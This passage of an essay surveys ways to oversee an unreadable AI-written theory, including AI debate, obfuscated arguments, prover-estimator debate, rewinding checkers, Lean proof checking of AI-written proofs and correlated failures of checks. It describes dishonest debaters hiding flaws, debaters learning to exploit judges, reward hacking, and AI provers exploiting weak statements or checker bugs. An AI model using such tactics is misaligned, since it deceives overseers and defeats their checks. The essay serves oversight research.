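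Even then, the proof shows only that the summary covers everything in the theory. If the theory had no mechanism for clarithromycin, the sound summary of the other 99 drugs would give a range of 1 to 1.2, and the computer would correctly prove that this range covers everything in the theory.

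## Can AI debaters lead a person to the passage that matters?

A reader with a tree of summaries still has to guess which branch to read in detail. AI debaters that have processed the whole theory might be able to identify the right one, and each can win by showing the judge a passage that undermines the other's case.

### A text that helps people predict

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes a kind of text that such systems could argue over. It is meant for data that nobody could study in full, such as billions of past cases. A machine searches for a text, Z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict these cases. Barnes's test for explanations comes from a version of this idea, imitative generalization. The machine looks for the Z that maximizes

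log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the probability people give Z before seeing any data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone who takes Z as true would give to y, the actual outcome of case x. The Σ adds up the logarithms for all the cases. People supply these probabilities for a sample of texts and cases, and neural networks learn to imitate them for the rest. Once the machine has found the best Z, people use it to answer new questions.

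The Scientist AI's rule for weighting theories has nearly the same form. The logarithm of a theory's weight contains a similar sum over the data, but with a penalty for the theory's length in place of people's sense of what is plausible.

Suppose one text claims that asthma protects pneumonia patients, and another claims that doctors treat patients with asthma more aggressively. If both lead people to the same predictions, the more plausible one wins. But enough data can outweigh plausibility, just as it can outweigh length. Even if people found the first text 1,000 times less plausible, it would win by making each of 10,000 records 0.1% more probable.

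People could read Z if it were a few pages long. But Christiano suggested that Z might have to be more like a library, perhaps trillions of words long, to do better than people can by explicit reasoning. It might exist only as the output of another network that produces any part on request. Two AI systems could then debate what to predict about a case, assuming that everything in Z is true. They would cite small parts of Z, and the judge would not have to understand the rest.

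Christiano later doubted this. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he wrote about a year later that Z would have to reflect the structure of the neural network it was competing with. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed AI debate with Christiano, wrote in 2022 that Z would probably end up being the network's weights. If they are right, a theory in words can't match the network's accuracy, and people who want that accuracy would still have to interpret its weights. Barnes has suggested a compromise in which Z is a network whose parts carry written labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People would reject labels that don't fit the way the parts connect.

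### Judging many claims at once

Debate may help people use Z to predict, because a single case may depend on only a few passages. It helps much less with Prior(Z), which covers the whole text. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, a long list of near-certain statements is almost certain to contain a false one. If 1,000 independent statements each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 0.004%.

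The machine only has to compare texts, so people could instead judge whether a change makes Z more or less plausible. But this is hard if the changed claim interacts with many others, because people can weigh only a few statements at a time, and a conflict may not show up in small groups of statements.

The probabilities of single claims and pairs of claims don't always show whether all the claims can be true together. On a roll of a four-sided die, the statements "it shows 1 or 2", "it shows 1 or 3" and "it shows 2 or 3" are each true half the time, and any two are both true a quarter of the time, but the three are never all true. If the last statement becomes "it shows 1 or 4", those figures stay the same, but all three are true whenever the die shows 1. A dishonest debater could quote the correct figures for pairs as evidence that three incompatible claims fit together. Researchers don't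 yet know how to recognize all the cases in which this trick works.

### Three choices among a hundred

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, each turn narrows the dispute.

Suppose the defender claims that nothing in the theory of a million mechanisms would lead a guardrail to approve a dangerous action. It splits this claim into 100 sub-claims, each covering 10,000 mechanisms. The challenger picks the weakest, and the defender splits that one into 100 claims about 100 mechanisms each. The challenger picks again, the defender lists the 100 mechanisms, and the challenger picks one. Three choices among 100 have narrowed a million mechanisms to one, such as "simvastatin is safe with every antibiotic".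 The judge has to decide whether that mechanism is true, and whether each list of sub-claims covered the claim above it.

A judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues analyse a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single wrong step. The judge reads the location of that step, then checks the step against its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most about log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake.

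Following a single path may also be the only option. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that breaking an AI system's short calculation into steps that people can judge can produce too many steps for the system to ever write out.

If the challenger chooses which mechanism to check, the judge finds the fatal one with probability c × d, where c is the chance that the challenger knows where it is and d is the judge's detection rate. If c is 0.5 and d is 0.7, that probability is 35%. With a random sample of 3,000 mechanisms, it is 0.3% at best. The challenger can also explain why the mechanism is wrong, which should raise d.

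A challenger can also expose an omission, unlike a random sample. It can claim that the theory has no mechanism for clarithromycin, and the defender can refute this by quoting one. If the defender can't, the judge learns of the gap without reading the theory.

For this to work, the challenger must either search the theory thoroughly or know enough about the world to recognize the mistake. It must also gain more by exposing the mistake than by helping the defender hide it. If both debaters are copies of the system that wrote the theory, they may share its false beliefs, and then neither will see a mistake to point out.

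### When nobody can find the flawed step

A challenger can also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated in *Debate update* (2020), which describes debates between people on physics questions. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater keeps changing what a word means, the opponent can question a saved copy of that debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

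An obfuscated argument is long and contains a few flawed steps. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits the chosen range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again.

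A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, since finding factors is known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to recognize. Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. In each round, they chose a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. After several rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer has many false but reasonable-sounding claims to build on, without knowing which are false.

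Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to expect.

The claim that a plan is safe might depend on 10,000 mechanisms in a theory. A challenger might correctly predict a 20% chance of disaster without being able to say which mechanism is false. If the judge insists on a named flaw, the dangerous plan goes ahead, but if the judge accepts warnings without one, a dishonest challenger can block any plan.

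Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the argument fails. The argument must therefore be either short enough for the search to find a single flaw or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. Anyone who has the resources to check every step of a short argument could have an AI checker read it from start to finish instead of holding a debate.

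### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, relieves the challenger of having to find the flaw. In the version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues set out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), a prover makes the argument and an estimator only gives probabilities:

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, such as "this plan is safe", and the estimator gives its probability. The prover earns a small reward that is larger the more the two agree.
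2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a few sub-claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is always the reverse of the prover's.
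5. The prover picks one sub-claim, ideally the one whose probability is furthest from the truth. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat for that sub-claim, with higher stakes each time.
6. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the prover and estimator score points by comparing the estimator's last probability with that judgment.

Suppose the plan is dangerous, and the prover splits its argument into ten sub-claims. Exactly one is false, but neither system can identify it. The estimator can report that one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This implies that the argument fails, although the estimator hasn't named a flaw. The prover will probably pick a true sub-claim, which the estimator gave a 90% chance of being true, so it can expose an error of only ten percentage points. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error is about one point.

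Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover, as long as each claim has few sub-claims. A dishonest prover therefore can't gain by obfuscating.

An honest prover's argument must also be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10, so a 1% chance of error in each could mean a 10% chance of error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is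 4 however many studies there are.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With ten sub-claims at each step, a debate needs six steps to reach one mechanism in a million. If ρ is 4, useful feedback takes on the order of 4⁶ debates, or about 4,000. If ρ is 10, it takes about a million, which is no better than picking sub-claims at random.

If a true argument is unstable, the prover may lose even though it is right. This error is safer for a guardrail because it blocks a harmless plan instead of approving a dangerous one. But it could happen often, since a typical safety argument fails if even one of the relevant mechanisms leads to harm.

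The method has other limits:

- The estimator's cost includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims. For 100, as in the tree of summaries, it is 2^300, which no computer could handle.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers. Ordinary training might not find it.
- The guarantee is about average scores over many questions. It supports using debate to train honest systems, but doesn't show that the winner of a particular debate is right.
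- It does not cover people who make systematic mistakes in the final judgment.

The theory is also still changing. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers found and fixed the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in future requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims, where every step matters, and using prover-estimator debate for conclusions that draw on much uncertain evidence.

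### Checks with known error rates

A person can also question one AI system without a second system to oppose it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) show what this can guarantee when the person sometimes makes mistakes. The person runs a series of checks, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough passes.

In a simple case, let a be the chance that a false claim passes a check, and h the chance that the person carries out the check wrongly. A false claim then passes all n checks with probability at most (a + h)^n. If the system answers every question adequately, a true claim passes them all with probability at least (1 − h)^n.

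Some calculations have a randomized check that a false claim about the result passes at most half the time. If the person errs in 5% of checks, eight checks are needed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, and a true claim may pass all eight only 66% of the time. If the person errs in 1% of checks, seven are enough, and a true claim passes all seven at least 93% of the time. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

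In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an organizer tests a conference schedule by checking one requirement at random. If the schedule fails only one of 1,000 requirements, it passes each check 99.9% of the time. Checks like this would be no better than random spot-checks at finding one fatal mechanism in a million.

Zhang and colleagues assume the error rates and don't measure them in people. Their simulations used a second language model as the checker, with mixed results. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

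In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use a checker that can save an AI system's state and restore it later. The system first works out a full record of its calculation, including the answers it claims that people or a database would give. The checker asks about one part of the record, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The system can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. The checker tests the calculation through an encoding that spreads errors, as in probabilistically checkable proofs, and compares a few of the claimed answers with real ones.

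Unlike debate, this method doesn't require one of two systems to be honest, but the result must be robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small share of the answers change. Random comparisons can then expose a false result, as checking random ballots can in an election audit. A result that one false mechanism can overturn isn't robust. The checker must also process a description of the entire calculation once in advance, and the guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

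Guan and colleagues tried the method on calculations that called a simple classifier of handwritten digits up to 67 million times. The checker called it only about 76 times, but checking was faster than redoing the calculation only when the calculation made more than about seven million calls. For the largest calculation, checking took an eighth as long as redoing it. These times exclude the processing done in advance.

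### How well judges do

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence about human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate or questioning an AI adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who questioned a single adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

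Debate helped, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments were that confident. A guardrail could therefore block an action when the judge is unsure.

AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

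*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. It compared debate with a single adviser that defended its own answer, which is a tougher comparison than an adviser that has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic improved the AI judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Later rebuttals added no measurable improvement, so one good critique may provide most of the benefit without further rounds.

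Where a critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. One-sided explanations have the opposite effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often, on average, when a plausible explanation came with them. Explanations written to persuade misled the judges no more than ordinary ones did.

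Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. These tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Of the manipulated debates, the study included only those that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller.

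Training could make debaters more honest or merely more persuasive. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides evidence that debate can reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what its developers intended. But Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the AI judge.

Debate experiments most resemble overseeing an unreadable theory when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single adviser in experiments of this kind in 2023 and 2024. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These results are encouraging for using debate to find out what a long theory contains. They are weaker evidence that debate can help a judge tell whether the theory is true, because the judges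 were answering questions about the hidden text, not looking for mistakes in it. Researchers could test whether debate exposes mistakes by planting false mechanisms in a large theory, then measuring how often challengers find them and how often judges agree.

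## What does machine-checked mathematics show about trusting what nobody has read?

Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have relied on computer work that nobody can check by hand. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of countries. They then used thousands of hours of computer time to show that it couldn't contain any of them. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) call this one of the first cases in which verifying a proof and understanding it began to diverge.

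### Proof or experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem had changed what "proof" means. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, going through it step by step to see that it was right. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of this proof, so anyone who accepted the theorem also had to believe that the program and the machine had worked properly. The evidence for that comes from engineering and experience, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment.

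Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians whose colleague Simon, a genius, proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to justify new ones with only the words "Simon says". The others accept these too, because Simon's earlier results were so good. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" was the same kind of appeal to authority, although people have better evidence for trusting computers.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, a sequence of valid steps is a proof whether or not anyone can follow it. People want to survey a proof to be sure that it is one, and a computer gives them another way to be sure.

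In 1998, Tyler Burge addressed the claim about experiments. Someone who works through a long proof by hand depends on memory for the earlier steps. Memory can fail, but Burge argued that it only preserves the reasoning and adds no evidence. He thought a computer could pass on mathematical knowledge in a similar way, and that people may accept its results unless they have reason to doubt them.

An overseer can agree with both replies and still distrust an AI system's proof. Teller's reply leaves open how reliable the check is, and Burge's permission no longer applies when there is reason for doubt, such as developers having rewarded the system for proofs that look convincing. The usual solution is to have a separate, much simpler program check the AI system's proof, so that nobody has to trust the AI system.

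### What a proof checker does

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

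The kernel checks every step, so it avoids the weakness of sampling. Yu and Jia discuss a 2016 proof that includes a 200-terabyte record of a computer search, and object that even billions of random samples would cover a negligible fraction of such a record. The bigger problem is that a single invalid step can ruin a proof, and samples could easily miss that step unless someone has first rewritten the proof in a probabilistically checkable form. A computing cluster can check the whole record in about two days.

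Lean's users build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). To know what a Lean proof has established, a reader can skip the proof but must read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and any axioms.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

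∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0

In words, for every even whole number n above 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0. This is not Goldbach's conjecture, though it looks like it because n − p − q = 0 normally means that n = p + q. ℕ contains no negative numbers, and Lean defines 3 − 5 in ℕ as 0, so the equation holds whenever p + q is at least n. For n = 100, the primes 101 and 2 will do. There are infinitely many primes, so a large enough p always exists, and Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, which would be valid but have nothing to do with Goldbach's problem.

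Mistakes that make a statement false are less dangerous than mistakes that make it too weak. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and Lean will reject every attempted proof. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, so a system that searches for anything Lean will accept is more likely to prove it.

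In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it had.

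The definitions can be long too. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a group, because the theorem would then be false. But if a definition lets in groups that don't belong, the theorem becomes weaker and the proof still works.

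Axioms are easier to check, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. The check matters because an author can declare any statement as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, and one contradictory axiom is enough to prove anything.

### How OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof won acceptance

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In 2026 OpenAI produced a proof, written by AI and checked in Lean, that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

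In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that "the hard question is not whether the formal proof is valid". A computer settles that. They had to find out whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. In an update on 3 November, they reported that they were comparing the theorem's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal account.

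By 25 November they had found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission no proof checker would have detected.

### Seventeen million lines accepted in a day

Acceptance came much faster for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a body of Lean code, with no paper. The code has 17 million lines. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed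 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At ten minutes a page, one reviewer working full time would need 25 years to read them.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four checks that Buzzard had proposed only nine days before:

1. The statement has to be correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
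2. The code has to compile, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. The proof has to be valid. Several checkers examined the exported proof, including Lean's kernel and programs that other people had written in different programming languages.

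So people had read the statement, a few lines long, and the definitions behind it, while computers checked the rest. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that the statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit the proof. The Yang–Mills committee had no such statement and had to work out its own tests. This is a good reason for overseers to have independent experts write down what a system must prove before it starts work.

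### How readable the proofs are

Formal proofs used to take people years. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, reports that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result, but his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He would make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. It compiled after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

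Much of this length comes from the way AI systems write. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) describes a project to formalize the proof of the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. An AI system called Gauss finished the main theorem in five days, and the project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. A later clean-up cut it to 60,000 and was harder than generating the code. Gauss had written some very complex proofs hundreds of lines long, and had also proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. For the 24-dimensional version, Hales reports a reduction from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

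The Scientist AI's preference for short theories should remove some of this kind of padding, but even 200,000 lines of Lean is more than anyone would want to read.

### Is an unread proof enough?

Yu and Jia describe two camps. Traditionalists hold that an argument isn't a proof if no human mind can follow it, and that a 200-terabyte record explains no more than an oracle would. Accelerationists are happy to let machines lead. They point out that mathematicians used Newton's calculus for over a century before making it rigorous, and they expect new insights to emerge once there are enough formal theorems.

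If the only aim is to find out whether a theorem is true, a checker is better than human readers. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, supervised AI agents that wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to prove a result in quantum complexity theory. Along the way they corrected conditions and error bounds in the published proof. OpenAI's October papers also provide some evidence, since three of them contained a sign error and none of those three had come with Lean code.

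Checkers can have faults. Yu and Jia mention a bug in Coq, another proof checker, that briefly let it certify false theorems in the early 2010s, and Buzzard notes that Lean has had a similar bug. Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs, because a system that tries everything might exploit a bug that a human author would never come across. Using several independently written checkers is good protection, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Yu and Jia would still worry about the compilers and processors that the checkers rely on. These have had faults as well, but different machines are very unlikely to accept the same false proof by accident.

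The traditionalists are right that checking a proof doesn't give people an understanding of it. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. This delay does little harm for a theorem, because people already know what the statement means. But people will rely on a theory of the world to answer questions that nobody has asked yet, and overseers who don't understand the theory will find it hard to predict where it will go wrong.

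Yu and Jia suggest a compromise in which every proof must have a shortened version that the reader has time to read and that stays close enough to the original. For a huge proof, this could be one readable fragment, with cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from a text) in place of the rest. A reader can use a hash to check that nobody has altered the missing part, but not that it is correct. Yu and Jia acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure how much meaning the shortened version loses.

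### Valid reasoning from false assumptions

A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. That is usually enough in pure mathematics, but it isn't enough in physics. The Yang–Mills proof establishes that the theory makes mathematical sense, but only experiments can show how well it describes real particles. Similarly, if a medical theory written in Lean wrongly assumed that asthma protects pneumonia patients wherever they are, Lean would accept a proof that pneumonia patients with asthma are safer at home than similar patients without it.

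Proof checking also saves much less reading when the text is a theory of the world. The Riemann proof has a statement a few lines long, some definitions and 17 million lines that follow by logic. In a causal theory, most mechanisms are claims about the world that don't follow from the others, so they are like axioms, and people have to judge them. If 300,000 of a million mechanisms followed from the rest, a checker could verify those, but one reviewer judging 10,000 a year would still need 70 years for the other 700,000.

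### AI-written models that run but don't match

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested how much mechanical checks can reveal about AI-written models of the world. They gave five language models short descriptions of situations and asked for a formal model of each that listed the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state, and what each player could observe. The researchers had written their own reference models for nine simple games. Each language model tried each of these games three times, producing 135 formal models.

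The mechanical check tested whether a model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to 1. Of the 135 models, 134 passed, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly.

To measure how close the others came, Djaffal and colleagues first matched up players, states and actions, so that a model lost nothing for using different names. They then compared what could happen in the first three moves. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the AI-written model reproduces, and precision is the share of the AI-written model's structure that the reference supports. The two combine into a score called F1:

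F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

As a simplified example, suppose the reference has 10 possible moves, and the AI-written model includes 8 of them plus 32 others. Coverage is 80%, precision is 20% (8 of 40), and F1 is 0.32. The 134 valid models had an average F1 of 0.37, and half of them scored below 0.18.

The main problem in the games was extra structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the instructions explicitly ruled out, and produced a model with 101 states and an F1 of 0.04. All 27 of its game models passed the mechanical check, but only one matched the reference. Nine of the game models produced by Llama 3.3 70B, a much older language model, matched. An automated checklist of expected content did not distinguish good game models from bad ones, because all 135 passed it.

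Fewer than four fifths of the models may have been wrong, because a situation can have several reasonable models and the score penalizes one for dividing events more finely than the reference does. When Djaffal and colleagues tried their scoring on ten handwritten models that should have done nearly perfectly, three scored only between 0.68 and 0.78. Their study used nine small games. It also switched off the language models' reasoning and counted only first attempts, so current systems might do better with reasoning and more attempts. The study didn't test whether planning with a mismatched model leads to worse actions. The invented bids are a clear mistake, though, and they changed which strategies were available to the players.

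In more open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models tended to leave things out instead, reproducing only 21% to 38% of the structure the researchers expected. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers derived the references from their own list of criteria.

A large theory of the world would have no reference to compare it with, but one of the study's other tests doesn't need one. Djaffal and colleagues described a robot in a personnel department that receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence, and they changed only the location. Llama 3.3 produced a model for one location in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps, while for another location the same complaint led through a chain of 16 states. Overseers could test a theory this way, by changing details that shouldn't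 matter and looking for mechanisms that change with them. They would still have to decide which details shouldn't matter, and the test would miss any mistake that appears in every version.

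## Which errors would pass every one of these checks?

Many errors that pass one check will fail another. A random sample will probably miss a single false mechanism, but an AI reviewer that reads the whole theory may catch it. A failure too rare to turn up in queries may be obvious in the text. A debater can quote an exception left out of the summaries.

Errors likely to pass all these checks include missing mechanisms, mechanisms that are right individually but wrong in combination, familiar terms whose meanings have shifted, and false beliefs that the checkers share with the theory's author.

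### Why misses don't simply multiply

Suppose overseers have three checks, each of which misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, an error gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In a theory with 1,000 errors, about one would go undetected.

Now suppose that 5% of errors are invisible to every check, and that each check misses 10% of the rest. The share that gets past all three is

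0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

so about 51 flaws survive. A fourth check would bring this down to 50, and no number of further checks would bring it any lower. (Each check in this example misses 14.5% of errors overall. If each missed only 10% overall, the combined figure would still be 5.0%.)

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this formula to explain why combining AI models often helps less than expected. It also proves that comparing models two at a time can't reveal how often they all fail together. Planting known errors doesn't establish that rate either, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

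Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

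The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. Instead, two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small problem, and that voting might still be worthwhile. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently when those programs must almost never fail.

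### Missing mechanisms

In 1989, researchers studying how alcohol affects felodipine, a blood-pressure drug, used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol. The patients' felodipine levels were far higher than expected because the juice blocks the same enzyme that clarithromycin does.

An AI system trained on earlier medical records would probably have written a theory with no mechanism for grapefruit juice's effect on drugs, because hardly any records noted who drank the juice. Samples, explanations and summaries of the theory would not include the missing mechanism, and a proof checker would find nothing wrong. In queries about past patients, the effect would look like ordinary variation. A debater could point out the gap only if it already suspected that the juice mattered.

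AI reviewers are poor at finding omissions even when the source they are given contains the missing fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations along with notes that contained one planted error. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

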